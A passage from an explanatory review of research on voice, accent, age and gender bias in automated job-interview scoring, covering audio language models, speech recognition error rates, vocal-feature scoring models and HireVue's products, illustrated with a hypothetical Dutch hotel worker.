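A low bias score can also be misleading. When Lin and colleagues asked models to review job candidates, most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay, which leaves little room for bias to show. Test answers that are clearly excellent or poor would have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues avoided this by giving each invented applicant one or two realistic weaknesses, so that the decision could go either way.

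### When the judge changes the finding

Some experiments need a judge because the model produces text instead of a decision. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether three audio language models gave worse advice to speakers with certain accents. They cloned the voices of one man and one woman for each of six English accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, American and southern British. They recorded 40 questions in each voice, once fluently and once with hesitations, which made 960 recordings and, with three models, 2,880 interactions. The judges read the models' replies without hearing the speaker or knowing the accent, so the voice could not bias them.

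The first judge, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash, rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Its ratings didn't differ significantly by accent overall, partly because it gave so many replies a 3. When it compared replies in pairs, the Eastern European voices did worst, with 142 wins and 192 losses, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. But the researchers took those pairs from the scenarios with the highest, middle and lowest bias in the first round, which may have exaggerated the gap.

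In the third method, best-worst scaling, the judge saw the replies to all six accents together and picked the most and least helpful. The researchers converted these choices into a share of preference for each accent. If accent made no difference, each share would be about 0.167. The AI judge's shares ranged from 0.151 to 0.184, and none differed significantly from the American share.

Eighteen people did a similar task with four replies at a time and found clear differences. The replies' shares ranged from 0.114 for the Eastern European accent to 0.249 for the Indian one. Replies to the Eastern European and Chinese voices did significantly worse than replies to the American voices (0.202). Using only the AI judge's best-worst rankings would have given a null result.

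When people and the AI judge ranked the same replies, they agreed on the worst one 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The AI judge seems to have responded to the same differences, but less strongly. The same 18 people produced all 420 human rankings, and the standard analysis treats each ranking as independent, so the real uncertainty in the human result is probably larger than reported.

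Eastern European women got the least helpful replies of all twelve combinations of accent and gender, with an average rating of 3.15 out of 5 from the AI judge. Southern British women got the most helpful, at 3.62. Replies to Eastern European men scored 0.38 points higher than replies to Eastern European women, but among American and southern British speakers, women got better replies than men. The replies were equally polite to everyone. Poorly rated replies tended to be vague and were typically about half as long as good ones.

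But one woman's cloned voice represented all Eastern European women in this experiment. A peculiarity of her voice or of the cloning could have produced the same result, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations. The models also named the accents correctly only 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% by guessing, and answered "American" in 95% of cases. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can treat speakers differently without being able to identify their accents. Alternatively, cloning may have weakened the accents, as it seems to have done in Yang and colleagues' Mandarin experiment.

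### Voice changes compared with trivial changes

In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared changes of voice with changes in the order of multiple-choice options, which should not matter. Their benchmark, BiasInEar, contains general-knowledge questions spoken in English, Chinese and Korean, with seven regional accents and a male and a female synthetic voice. They tested nine models with the options in the original order and in reverse.

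Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 80% and 82% of the English questions correctly, depending on the voice, when the options were in the original order. Reversing the order lowered its accuracy by 0.75 to 4.5 points for all six English voices. In Chinese, the largest drop was 6.75 points.

The researchers also measured how consistently each model answered, using entropy, which is 0 when a model always picks the same option and 1 when it spreads its answers evenly over all four. The average pairwise entropy shift (APES) is the average difference in entropy between two conditions, such as two accents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.060 between accents and 0.101 between orders of the answer options. In the other four models compared, the shift was about 1.5 to 2 times as large for option order as for accent.

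APES suits this comparison because reversing the options moves the right answer to a different letter, so a measure that counted matching letters would make even a perfect model look inconsistent. However, APES ignores which option the model chose, so it would be zero if a change of accent moved a model from always choosing B to always choosing C.

The accent effect stayed about the same in four of the five models when clones of three real speakers replaced the standard synthetic voices. In the fifth, Gemma 3n E2B, it fell from 0.125 to 0.027, so the method used to make the voices still mattered. Changing the speed of the cloned recordings by a quarter in either direction had a larger effect than halving the volume or raising it by half. This complicates tests of age, because older people tend to speak more slowly. Equalising the pace removes part of what makes a voice sound old, but otherwise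 researchers cannot tell whether the model reacted to slowness or to other signs of age.

BiasInEar does not show that voice bias in hiring is minor. The order of options, or of criteria in a scoring prompt, can change any candidate's result, but an employer can randomise it so that nobody is consistently worse off. Marijke has the same voice in every interview, so even a small penalty for it could recur across employers that use similar software. The questions in BiasInEar also have one right answer, whereas scoring an interview answer takes judgement. The effect of voice also differs between models. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias in spoken questions, the speaker's gender and accent barely affected Qwen2-Audio but significantly shifted LLaMA-Omni's answers.

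## Speech recognition errors in interviews scored from transcripts

When a system scores interviews from transcripts, a candidate's voice can affect the score only through speech recognition errors. Researchers measure these errors with the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If the recogniser transcribes "logged" as "locked" in a twelve-word answer and makes no other mistakes, the word error rate is 1/12, or 8.3%.

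### Error rates by group

The best-known evidence dates from 2020, when Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 2,000 matched recordings of Black and white Americans through five commercial speech recognisers. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for the Black speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it mainly to the part of the software that processes sound.

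*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports an error rate of about 4.4% for the best speech recognisers, down from 20–30% in 2005. The top system gets around 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5–12% in spontaneous speech, which is closer to how people talk in an interview.

Individual error rates can differ widely from those averages. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, on five-minute recordings of thirteen speakers. The average word error rate was 9.88%, and nine of the speakers were between 6% and 8.5%, but the full range was 3.06% to 32.39%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an error rate of "about 10%" even if the rate for a particular candidate would be over 30%.

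Accent explains some of the spread. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or southern British accent with whichever accent had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented English), and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. These gaps are bigger than most accented speakers would face because they use the worst accent in each set, and the averages include some weak early systems. But in one of the two sets that improved, even the recogniser that was most accurate on Vietnamese accents had a gap of 10 points.

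A newer recogniser can also be much worse for a particular group. On one set of English sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with MMS, a 2023 system that Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages, than with a version of Whisper. Developers would often miss such a change, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations that Metzger and colleagues found in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity.

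Error rates also depend on how a company sets up its recogniser. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) collected 2,919 recordings of 90 people asking questions about their finances, for the British bank NatWest. They grouped the speakers as Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British, and made degraded copies of the recordings with noise, echo and telephone-quality sound. When the recogniser Qwen3-ASR processed each recording whole, its error rates were between 10.2% and 11.8% for all four groups. When it processed the audio in one-second chunks, imitating live transcription, the error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and around 13% for the other groups.

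The recognisers did not always make the most errors on foreign speakers. Whisper Turbo made the fewest errors on the non-British group (14.9%) and the most on southern English speakers (18.2%). Sound quality mattered more than accent for most of the recognisers. The average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings and 28.6% on copies that imitated poor devices, so Marijke's laptop microphone could easily do her more harm than her accent.

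Some features of an accent or dialect hardly show up in the word error rate. Mojarad and Tang studied 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers for *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Shortening the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'", mostly caused errors in that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Marijke's "logged" is probably like "tes'", putting only that one word at risk.

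HireVue, a large supplier of automated video interviews, transcribes answers with Rev.ai, and its *AI Readiness Guide* gives an average English word error rate below 10%. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one vendor in Sheard's research, *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, also reports a rate below 10% for speakers in the United States, but 12% to 22% for non-native speakers, with Chinese speakers at the top of that range.

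Findings on gender are mixed. Most of the studies reviewed in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found higher error rates for women, but some found no difference and others found higher rates for men. In *Voice of India* (2026), a large benchmark of Indian speech, recognisers performed slightly better on women's speech. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested software that transcribes sounds instead of words and found similar error rates for men and women in three of their four datasets.

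Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, think the methods are largely to blame. In one widely used dataset, the error rate for men was twice that for women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American. Many datasets are too small. They calculate that if individual error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes about 35 speakers per group to detect a ten-point gap reliably. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a five-point gap would take about 140 per group.

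Age looks similar, at least for people of working age. Herron and colleagues report that researchers agree recognisers do worse with children, but disagree on whether they do worse with older adults. In *Voice of India*, speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those over 46. In *WildElder* (2025), which covers elderly Chinese speakers, error rates are fairly stable from age 70 to 85 and rise sharply only after that. Illness may matter more than age itself. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia, and quieter voices and more uneven loudness were associated with more errors. At 62, Marijke is more likely to be mistranscribed because of her accent than because of her age.

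By far the largest gaps in error rates are between hearing speakers and those who are deaf or hard of hearing. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran recordings of 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people through recognisers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average word error rate was 52.6% for the first group and 5.0% for the second. The study was small, but the error rate varied plausibly with intelligibility, from 9.5% for speakers the researchers classed as highly intelligible to 85.9% for the least intelligible. The rate was 80.5% for people who lost their hearing before they learned to speak and 37.1% for those who lost it later.

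A recogniser can adapt to one deaf person's voice. In a preliminary test, *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) cut the error rate from 53% to 27% by having people record extra phrases over four rounds. A job applicant doing a single interview has no chance to train the recogniser this way. A deaf woman's discrimination complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue concerns such an interview.

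### One wrong word

Suppose Marijke's next answer is "The hotel was overbooked by sixty rooms, and I found every guest a bed," which is fourteen words long. Here are three ways a recogniser might get it wrong.

| Transcript | Word error rate | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel was overbooked by sixty rooms, and I found every guest a **bet**. | 7.1% | The mistake is obvious, and so is the right word |
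| Hotel was **overbook** by sixty rooms, and I **find** every guest a bed. | 21.4% | It is clumsy, but every fact survives |
| The hotel was overbooked by **six** rooms, and I found every guest a bed. | 7.1% | It reads perfectly, and her achievement is a tenth of the size |

A Dutch accent makes "bet" quite likely, for the same reason as "locked". The transcript with "six" is the most worrying because it gives readers no reason to check the recording, although its word error rate is a third of the clumsy version's.

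Haq and colleagues found this confusion in their banking data, where the recognisers sometimes transcribed "sixty" as "sixteen" or "six" and the assistant then calculated a customer's spending over the wrong number of days. The recognisers got the name of a common British shop right in 56.3% of 2,703 attempts. They transcribed "last quarter" exactly 43.3% of the time, and occasionally turned it into "last water".

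Recognisers with lower word error rates generally led to more correct responses from the assistant (the correlation was −0.93), so word error rate is useful for choosing between products. But it can mislead in particular cases. When another person talked over the speaker, the chunked version of Qwen3-ASR had a word error rate of 49.8%, yet the assistant still got 67% of the requests right, because most of the errors were filler and the financial terms were transcribed correctly. In an interview, the words that matter are presumably numbers, job titles, the names of tools, and "not". *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tried measures that compare meanings instead of counting words, and found biases against some groups of speakers that word error rate had missed.

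Speech recognisers seem to typically make mistakes that read like fluent speech. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* tested Arabic speech in noise and found that human listeners mostly left out the words they couldn't catch, while the software more often substituted or added something plausible. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper also invents sentences where there is no speech, and does so more for speakers with long pauses. The transcript of a candidate who stops to think could therefore include a sentence she never said.

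*Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment in which subtitle errors also led human viewers to give lower ratings to both the speaker and the content. Ratings fell by about the same amount for a standard and a non-standard accent, though the two accents in the videos differed only slightly. If subtitles contain more errors for accented candidates, as other research on video interviews suggests, those candidates will be marked down for them more often.

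### Unequal errors, similar scores

Transcription errors affect hiring decisions only if they change the interview scores, and the most direct test found that they changed the scores little, if at all. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed the interviews in five ways, once by human and four times by machine. They compared the accuracy of the machine transcripts for people who spoke English as a second language and everyone else, for people of colour and white people (with a separate comparison for Black people), and for men and women.

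The commercial recognition services showed significant bias in nearly all of these comparisons, and the size of the bias varied by service.

Hickman and colleagues then trained models on each kind of transcript to reproduce the interviewees' observed scores on several qualities, and tested the models for measurement bias. They checked whether the models' scores tracked the observed scores equally closely for different groups, and whether the gap between two groups' average scores was larger or smaller in the models' scores than in the observed ones. They found no meaningful bias on either check.

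One likely reason is the sheer number of words. Five answers of 300 words each make 1,500, so the difference between a 5% and a 10% error rate is 75 extra mistakes. Many of these will fall on words that contribute nothing to the score, and the rest can push it up as well as down. To a first approximation, then, the errors add random noise. If the model's scores correlate with the observed ones at *r* when the transcript is perfect, and the errors add noise with a variance of *v* times the variance of the scores, the correlation becomes

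$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

Suppose *r* is 0.60, and *v* is 0.02 for native speakers and 0.05 for second-language speakers. The correlations are then 0.594 and 0.586. The recogniser is clearly biased, since it adds two and a half times as much noise for second-language speakers, but a sample of a thousand people would be too small to distinguish the two correlations.

Training may also help, because each model learned from the same kind of transcript that it later scored. It could learn to rely on words the recogniser usually gets right and give little weight to those it often garbles. A company that trains its model on careful human transcripts and then uses it to score machine ones would lose that protection.

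Both checks also take the observed scores as the standard, so neither would detect a penalty that the model had copied from human raters. Hickman and colleagues showed that transcription errors added little bias of their own, but did not show that the scores were fair.

An older study of an automated speaking test, *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020), also found no effect of masks on scores. Automated and human scores had a correlation of 0.58 for test-takers in masks and 0.56 for the others. But masks changed the speech measurements only slightly, so this study was much less likely to find an effect on scores.

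### Where the null result may not hold

The noise argument no longer holds when the error rate is very high. If *v* is 1, so that the noise is as large as the signal, the correlation in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The errors would also stop being neutral and presumably lower the score, because a transcript with half its words wrong looks like a bad answer. Deaf candidates can face error rates this high, and Hickman and colleagues did not compare deaf and hearing candidates.

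Some candidates get no score. On an undated help page, HireVue explains that a recording can produce an unusable transcript, and lists "very strong accent" among the common causes, along with background noise and low volume. One failed answer causes the whole interview to fail with an "Insufficient Data" error. Depending on the employer, a recruiter may then watch the video or the application may stall. An audit that compares only scores would leave out these candidates, whose answers the recogniser transcribed worst.

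A live AI interviewer chooses its next question based on its transcript of what the candidate said, so transcription errors can change what the candidate is asked. This doesn't happen in a recorded interview with fixed questions. If the transcript has "six rooms", the software may ask Marijke why such a small problem took her all evening, and she will spend her next answer sorting out the confusion instead of describing her work. A careful human transcript made afterwards wouldn't fix this, because the error would already have changed the conversation.

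In the banking study, one customer asked "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" and the recogniser produced "Hi Monte Santesco last year", so the assistant did nothing. A bank customer can ask again, but a job candidate may not know that anything went wrong. Live systems also have to transcribe quickly, and the Scottish error rate doubled in a simulation of live transcription.

Newer scoring models may also handle transcription errors differently. Many employers' tools now prompt a general-purpose language model to rate the answer, and that model has not been trained on interviews transcribed by the same recogniser. It can probably work out from context that "a bet" should be "a bed", and so would penalise such errors less than the models Hickman and colleagues trained. But it might equally rate a garbled sentence as muddled thinking, and it has no way to recover the right number if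 the recogniser writes "six" for "sixty".

### What remains without the voice

In Rao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Gemini rated Indian and British job seekers' answers from Whisper transcripts, without the audio. After technical failures, 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts remained. On the five-point scales, the median ratings were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British ones. The gap was significant for both models on every measure except self-promotion, where it was significant only for GPT-4o.

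When Rao and colleagues controlled for features of the language such as sentence length, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. Longer sentences and easier language both lowered the scores. Hedging made no significant difference, although it did in the text-only benchmark of interview answers.

Transcription errors probably explain little of this. The researchers used Whisper's base model, one of the smaller versions, but they checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most mistakes were in names, which they had replaced with placeholders. They acknowledge that subtler errors may have affected the Indian transcripts in particular. Human transcripts, like those Hickman and colleagues had, would have shown how much the errors mattered.

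The study also has no human ratings of the same answers, so nobody can tell whether the language models marked the Indian candidates lower than a recruiter would have, or lower than their answers deserved. The British candidates were older on average and all spoke English as a first language, which makes a fair comparison even harder.

Whatever the explanation, the gap lies in the words, so a better recogniser would not remove it. This limits how far employers can reduce voice bias by scoring transcripts. If Marijke says "I work in hotels since twenty years", following Dutch sentence structure, a perfect recogniser will transcribe it exactly, and the scoring model can still give her a lower score for it.

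## Interview scoring models trained on vocal features

Some developers add measurements of the recording to the transcript, so a candidate's delivery counts directly towards the score. These models are easier to investigate than audio language models because researchers know which measurements the models use and can remove them.

### From recording to score

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, trained an interview scoring model on vocal features from mock interviews. In these interviews, 733 people, mostly students late in their degrees, recorded answers to six questions for a generic team-leader job.

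Software first measured each voice's pitch and loudness, how much successive vocal fold vibrations varied in length (jitter) and loudness (shimmer), and how the sound energy was spread over low and high frequencies. This spread partly depends on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat. For each measurement, the researchers calculated the median, variation and extremes within every answer, then averaged these over the person's answers to get 125 numbers per voice. Other systems also measure pauses and speaking rate.

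The researchers then added about 5,650 measures of language, mostly how often each person used particular words and phrases, and 250 of facial expressions and movement.

At least three trained research assistants watched each interview and rated, on five-point scales, whether they would hire the person and whether the person would do the job well. The researchers used the average of these ratings as the target for a random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees on different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. They trained it on four fifths of the interviewees, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until everyone had a score from a model trained without their data.

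An employer could instead fit the model to job outcomes, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. An undated HireVue help page describes comparing candidates with top performers in the same position. Outcomes are closer to what employers care about, but they are available only for people the company hired, and supervisors' ratings can reflect the same prejudice as interviewers' ratings.

### Where bias enters

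Bias can come from the ratings, from measurements that reveal who is speaking, and from groups with too few examples to learn from.

Researchers were worried about the ratings before these products were common. *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019), a study from the large US testing organisation Educational Testing Service, used 1,887 recorded answers from 254 people, with ratings from five judges. Two coders labelled each person's gender, race, age band, weight, attractiveness and accent, as well as the room behind them. A random forest given only these labels predicted which answers had above-average ratings with an F1 score of 0.74. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses above-average answers or wrongly picks others.) Random guessing scored 0.53, and a neural network that analysed the interviews themselves scored 0.73.

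This result is less damning than it looks because the same people appeared in the training and test data. Nine labels are enough to identify almost anyone among 254 people, so the model could have used them to match a person to the judges' ratings of their other answers. The results fit this explanation, since a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up the most similar cases, scored 0.71, while logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each label, scored only 0.57. The coders also agreed poorly about accents, so the study is especially weak evidence about accent.

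One response is to recruit more varied raters. For *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), who worked for the assessment company Aspiring Minds, collected videos from 810 jobseekers in the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere. At least five raters from a racially mixed panel scored each video for social skills such as confidence. The study's models, which used voice and facial measurements, made errors of similar size across gender and race, apart from one borderline racial difference.

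A mixed panel can't cancel out a prejudice that all its raters share, and checking the models against the panel's ratings would not reveal it. The company also dropped raters who disagreed too much with the others, which could remove the people who don't share a common prejudice.

Leaving a trait out of the model doesn't keep it out of the score, because measurements such as pitch and speaking rate give it away. A model with access to such measurements can even widen the gap in the ratings. Suppose it gives each candidate the average rating of people with the same measurements. Its scores will vary less than the ratings, because it can't predict everything about a person. If scores and ratings have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the scores is *r* times that of the ratings. But if the measurements reveal the candidate's group, the gap between the group averages stays the same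 in points. Measured in standard deviations, it therefore grows:

$$d_{\text{model}} \approx \frac{d_{\text{raters}}}{r}$$

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, found that a model widened the gender gap in hireability ratings of 511 students. Human raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations above men, and the model scored them 0.37 above. Dividing the human gap by the model's correlation with the ratings, 0.43, predicts a gap of about 0.26, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Hiring the top 10% by human rating would have selected equal shares of men and women. Hiring the top 10% by model score would have selected 11% of the women and 8% of the men, an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. However, the top 10% is only about 51 people, and replacing four of the selected women with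 men would have removed the difference.

The formula gives a more worrying result for accents. If raters deduct 0.47 standard deviations for an accent, as human listeners did in the experiments, and a model with a correlation of 0.66 can detect the accent, the penalty rises to about 0.71 standard deviations.

A model can misjudge speakers from a small group because the same cue can mean different things in different speakers. Suppose raters deduct three points from native speakers for each extra second of pausing, which they take as a sign of uncertainty, but nothing from second-language speakers, who are looking for a word. If only 5% of the training interviews come from second-language speakers, a model with a single weight for everyone will deduct about 2.85 points per second, even from the second-language speakers whom the raters did not penalize. A more flexible model could learn a separate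 rule for them, but only with enough examples. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, only 15% of the people in its latest rating sample were over 40. Booth and colleagues had six non-binary participants in their larger study and left them out of the analysis.

### What the voice adds and what it reveals

Before testing for gender bias, Booth and colleagues matched 262 men with 262 women so that the two groups had almost the same average rating. They then trained separate models on words, on voice, on face and movement, and on all three together.

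The table's first column gives the correlation between each model's ranking of the candidates and the raters' ranking. The second shows how well the model's measurements predicted gender, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adverse impact ratio assumes that an employer takes the top 10%. The last column gives the accuracy after the researchers removed the measurements that revealed gender.

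| Measurements | Accuracy | Predicts gender | Adverse impact ratio | Accuracy without gendered measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.52 | none left |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The voice alone predicted the ratings fairly well, but adding voice and face to the words improved accuracy by only 0.01. The raters probably gave high marks to confident, fluent speakers whose answers were also good, so the words already contained most of the useful information in the voice. Adding voice and face also lets the model identify a candidate's gender almost perfectly.

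The evidence that this changed who would be hired is weaker. The combined model was more accurate for women than for men, by 0.09, in all 100 repetitions of the analysis, but every repetition used the same 524 people. With 262 in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The adverse impact ratios are also uncertain because the top 10% is only 52 people. A ratio of 0.76 means roughly 22 or 23 of one gender and 29 or 30 of the other, and a model with no gender bias would give a split at least that uneven in three or more samples out of ten. The ratio of 0.52 for face and movement is harder to attribute to chance.

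The researchers removed the gendered measurements by training a model to predict gender, deleting the ten measurements it relied on most, and repeating this until its predictions were no better than chance. About two thirds of the word measurements remained, along with eight of the 125 voice measurements and none of the visual ones.

Deleting the voice measurements that revealed gender reduced voice-only accuracy from 0.35 to 0.11. The model could not have been using gender as a shortcut, because the candidates were matched so that men and women had the same average rating. The deleted measurements must therefore have contained information that mattered to the raters about how individual men and women spoke. Few voice measurements seem to be useful for scoring without also revealing gender.

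With all three kinds of measurement, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 0.08 and eliminated the difference in accuracy between men and women. Dropping the voice and face measurements lowered accuracy by only 0.01, but the remaining words still predicted gender at 0.73.

The researchers also tried standardising every measurement separately for men and women, a kind of adjustment the US has banned in hiring tests since 1991. The adjustment also worked badly. It made gender harder to predict from the voice (0.69) but much easier from the words (0.99), probably because most people never use most of the words on the list. After separate standardisation, the zero for an unused word becomes one number for every man and another for every woman.

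These studies tested only gender. Their samples were mostly students, which allowed few conclusions about age, and none of the studies compared accents. Age and accent are probably harder to identify from the voice than gender, but the correlations in the table don't show how a model would use either.

### The case for automated scoring

Industrial psychologists who build these tools argue that a carefully made model can predict job performance without disadvantaging protected groups. Two validation studies support this claim, but both were run by people with a stake in the result and deliberately left out vocal measurements.

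*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, used interviews from real applicants. Four of its five authors work for HireVue, and the fifth is at Utah State University. Thirty trained raters watched the answers and scored them for 15 skills, such as adaptability and problem solving, against written descriptions of good and bad answers. Models then learned to predict those scores from transcripts. The correlation between the models' scores and the raters' scores averaged 0.66.

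In five companies with 1,124 workers in total, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of job performance such as supervisors' ratings and customer satisfaction. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average score has about a 58% chance of being an above-average worker, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.32 for human ratings of structured interviews, which raises that chance to about 60%. The comparison is indirect because nobody rated the five groups' interviews by hand.

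Liff and colleagues also report some of the little evidence on age. In their main sample, applicants aged 40 or over scored between 0 and 0.04 standard deviations below younger ones on every skill, a negligible difference. Software guessed their ages from video thumbnails, with a reported accuracy of 91%. Wrong guesses would shrink a real gap but could not hide a large one. However, the 40-and-over group is broad and puts 62-year-olds with 41-year-olds. The researchers had no age data from the five companies, so they could not check whether the scores predicted performance equally well for older workers.

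The gaps are small partly because the training penalised the models for differences between groups as well as for inaccuracy. This penalty can also remove a group's advantage. Human raters scored the older applicants 0.15 standard deviations higher on service orientation, the skill that matters most for Marijke's job, but the difference in the model's scores was −0.01. Whether this change corrected a bias or hid a real strength depends on how the older applicants would have performed at work.

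In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and five colleagues, all Amazon employees, had 3,174 recently hired professionals record spoken answers to five workplace scenarios, and 40 psychologists scored the recordings. They gave the model only transcripts because they expected that a model trained on sound would pick up accent, pitch and other signs of group membership. The model's overall score correlated at 0.12 with managers' ratings of job performance, or 0.23 after correcting for unreliable ratings and for the fact that everyone in the study had already passed Amazon's selection process.

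The psychologists scored women 0.37 standard deviations above men, and the model scored them 0.36 above. Asian employees who had spent most of their lives outside English-speaking countries scored 0.56 standard deviations below white employees in the psychologists' ratings and 0.68 below in the model's. For Asian employees from English-speaking countries, the gap was 0.20 in both. Transcription errors may explain part of the first group's wider gap in the model's scores, since the word error rate was 21% for Chinese accents and 11% for American ones. The formula above would also predict some widening if the transcripts revealed who was a second-language speaker.

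Liu and colleagues ran the usual test for bias in hiring tests and found no sign that the scores predicted performance differently for different groups. But they calculated that their comparison of Asian and white employees had only a 41% chance of detecting a small difference. They did not report results by age.

In both studies, the raters heard the candidates' voices, so an accent could have lowered the marks that the models learned to predict. Without vocal measurements, a model can reproduce that penalty only through the transcript. This is a good reason to leave vocal measurements out, and doing so made the predictions only slightly worse in Booth and colleagues' data. Neither company's researchers tested whether including the voice would have improved predictions of job performance.

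### What HireVue scores

HireVue used to say that it collected data on intonation, inflection and emotions, according to *In re HireVue*, a page by the US privacy group EPIC. The company said that facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of the score and "the language used" for the rest. That split leaves no separate share for intonation, so HireVue either counted it as language or collected it without scoring it. The undated HireVue help page that mentions top performers also lists voice tone and speech rate among the things the algorithm considered. According to another undated version of that page, HireVue scores only language-based data.

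The end of facial analysis is easier to date. HireVue stopped using it in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021 (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The company said its language analysis had become more predictive. The help page that lists facial expressions therefore describes an older product.

HireVue's public statements are less clear about when it stopped scoring voices. In June 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that the assessments still considered "speech and word choices", which could mean tone of voice or only what candidates said. Liff and colleagues presented part of their research in 2022, and their models excluded pitch, cadence and tone, so HireVue had probably made the change by then. Other vendors have also dropped vocal inflection, according to SHRM, the US association for human resources staff.

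HireVue's main scoring product transcribes each answer, converts the text to numbers and predicts an expert's rating from them, according to a company product guide (HireVue, 2025). Recruiters then see candidates in ranked tiers. HireVue's *Better hiring science means better hiring results* says that the scoring ignores tone of voice, and the company's *AI Readiness Guide* says that it does not use accent or speech patterns either.

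HireVue also sells a conversational product, AI Interviewer, which can give candidates an English proficiency score based partly on fluency and pronunciation. HireVue sends the audio and transcript to another company, Speechace, for scoring. A hotel chain that turned on this feature would score Marijke's pronunciation directly, even though HireVue truthfully says that its AI-scored interviews ignore accents.

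## Hiring and promotion decisions by audio language models

An audio language model can judge a candidate without training on rated interviews. The employer supplies the recording and a written instruction, such as to decide whether the person should get the job, and the model answers yes or no. Because the model receives the whole recording, researchers cannot delete pitch from its inputs the way Booth and colleagues deleted it from their measurements, so they rely on matched-guise tests.

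The largest experiment on hiring and promotion decisions by audio language models, by Wu and colleagues, covers age, gender and accent but can't show which groups are disadvantaged. A much smaller one, by He and colleagues at Princeton University, shows which gender fared worse, but the gap might be due to chance.

### The FairDialogue test

Wu and colleagues built FairDialogue, a collection of about 7,200 clips of synthetic speech. GPT-4o wrote the scripts for six situations. In three, the speaker asks for a yes-or-no decision about a job interview, a task assignment or an award, and in the others for a recommendation of a career, a course or some entertainment. Each script takes about ten seconds to say and gives some background before a clear request. An invented example is "I've worked on a hotel reception desk for six years, though I'm still slow with new booking software. Would you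 hire me for guest support?" The researchers kept age, gender, accent and strong emotion out of the wording.

Text-to-speech software then read the scripts aloud in young and elderly, male and female voices, and in five accents (American, British, Indian, Australian and African). The researchers played the clips to two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They turned off random word choice wherever they could, so most changes in the models' decisions should come from differences between the clips.

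The table gives the Group Unfairness Score (GUS) for the interview decisions. Age and gender each have two groups, so a score of 0.2 means that roughly one decision in five changes when a voice from the other group speaks the same words.

| Model | Age | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.080 |
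| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

The scores for awards and assignments were broadly similar. In every model, age had the highest average score across the three kinds of decision, but it exceeded the score for gender by only 0.006 to 0.026.

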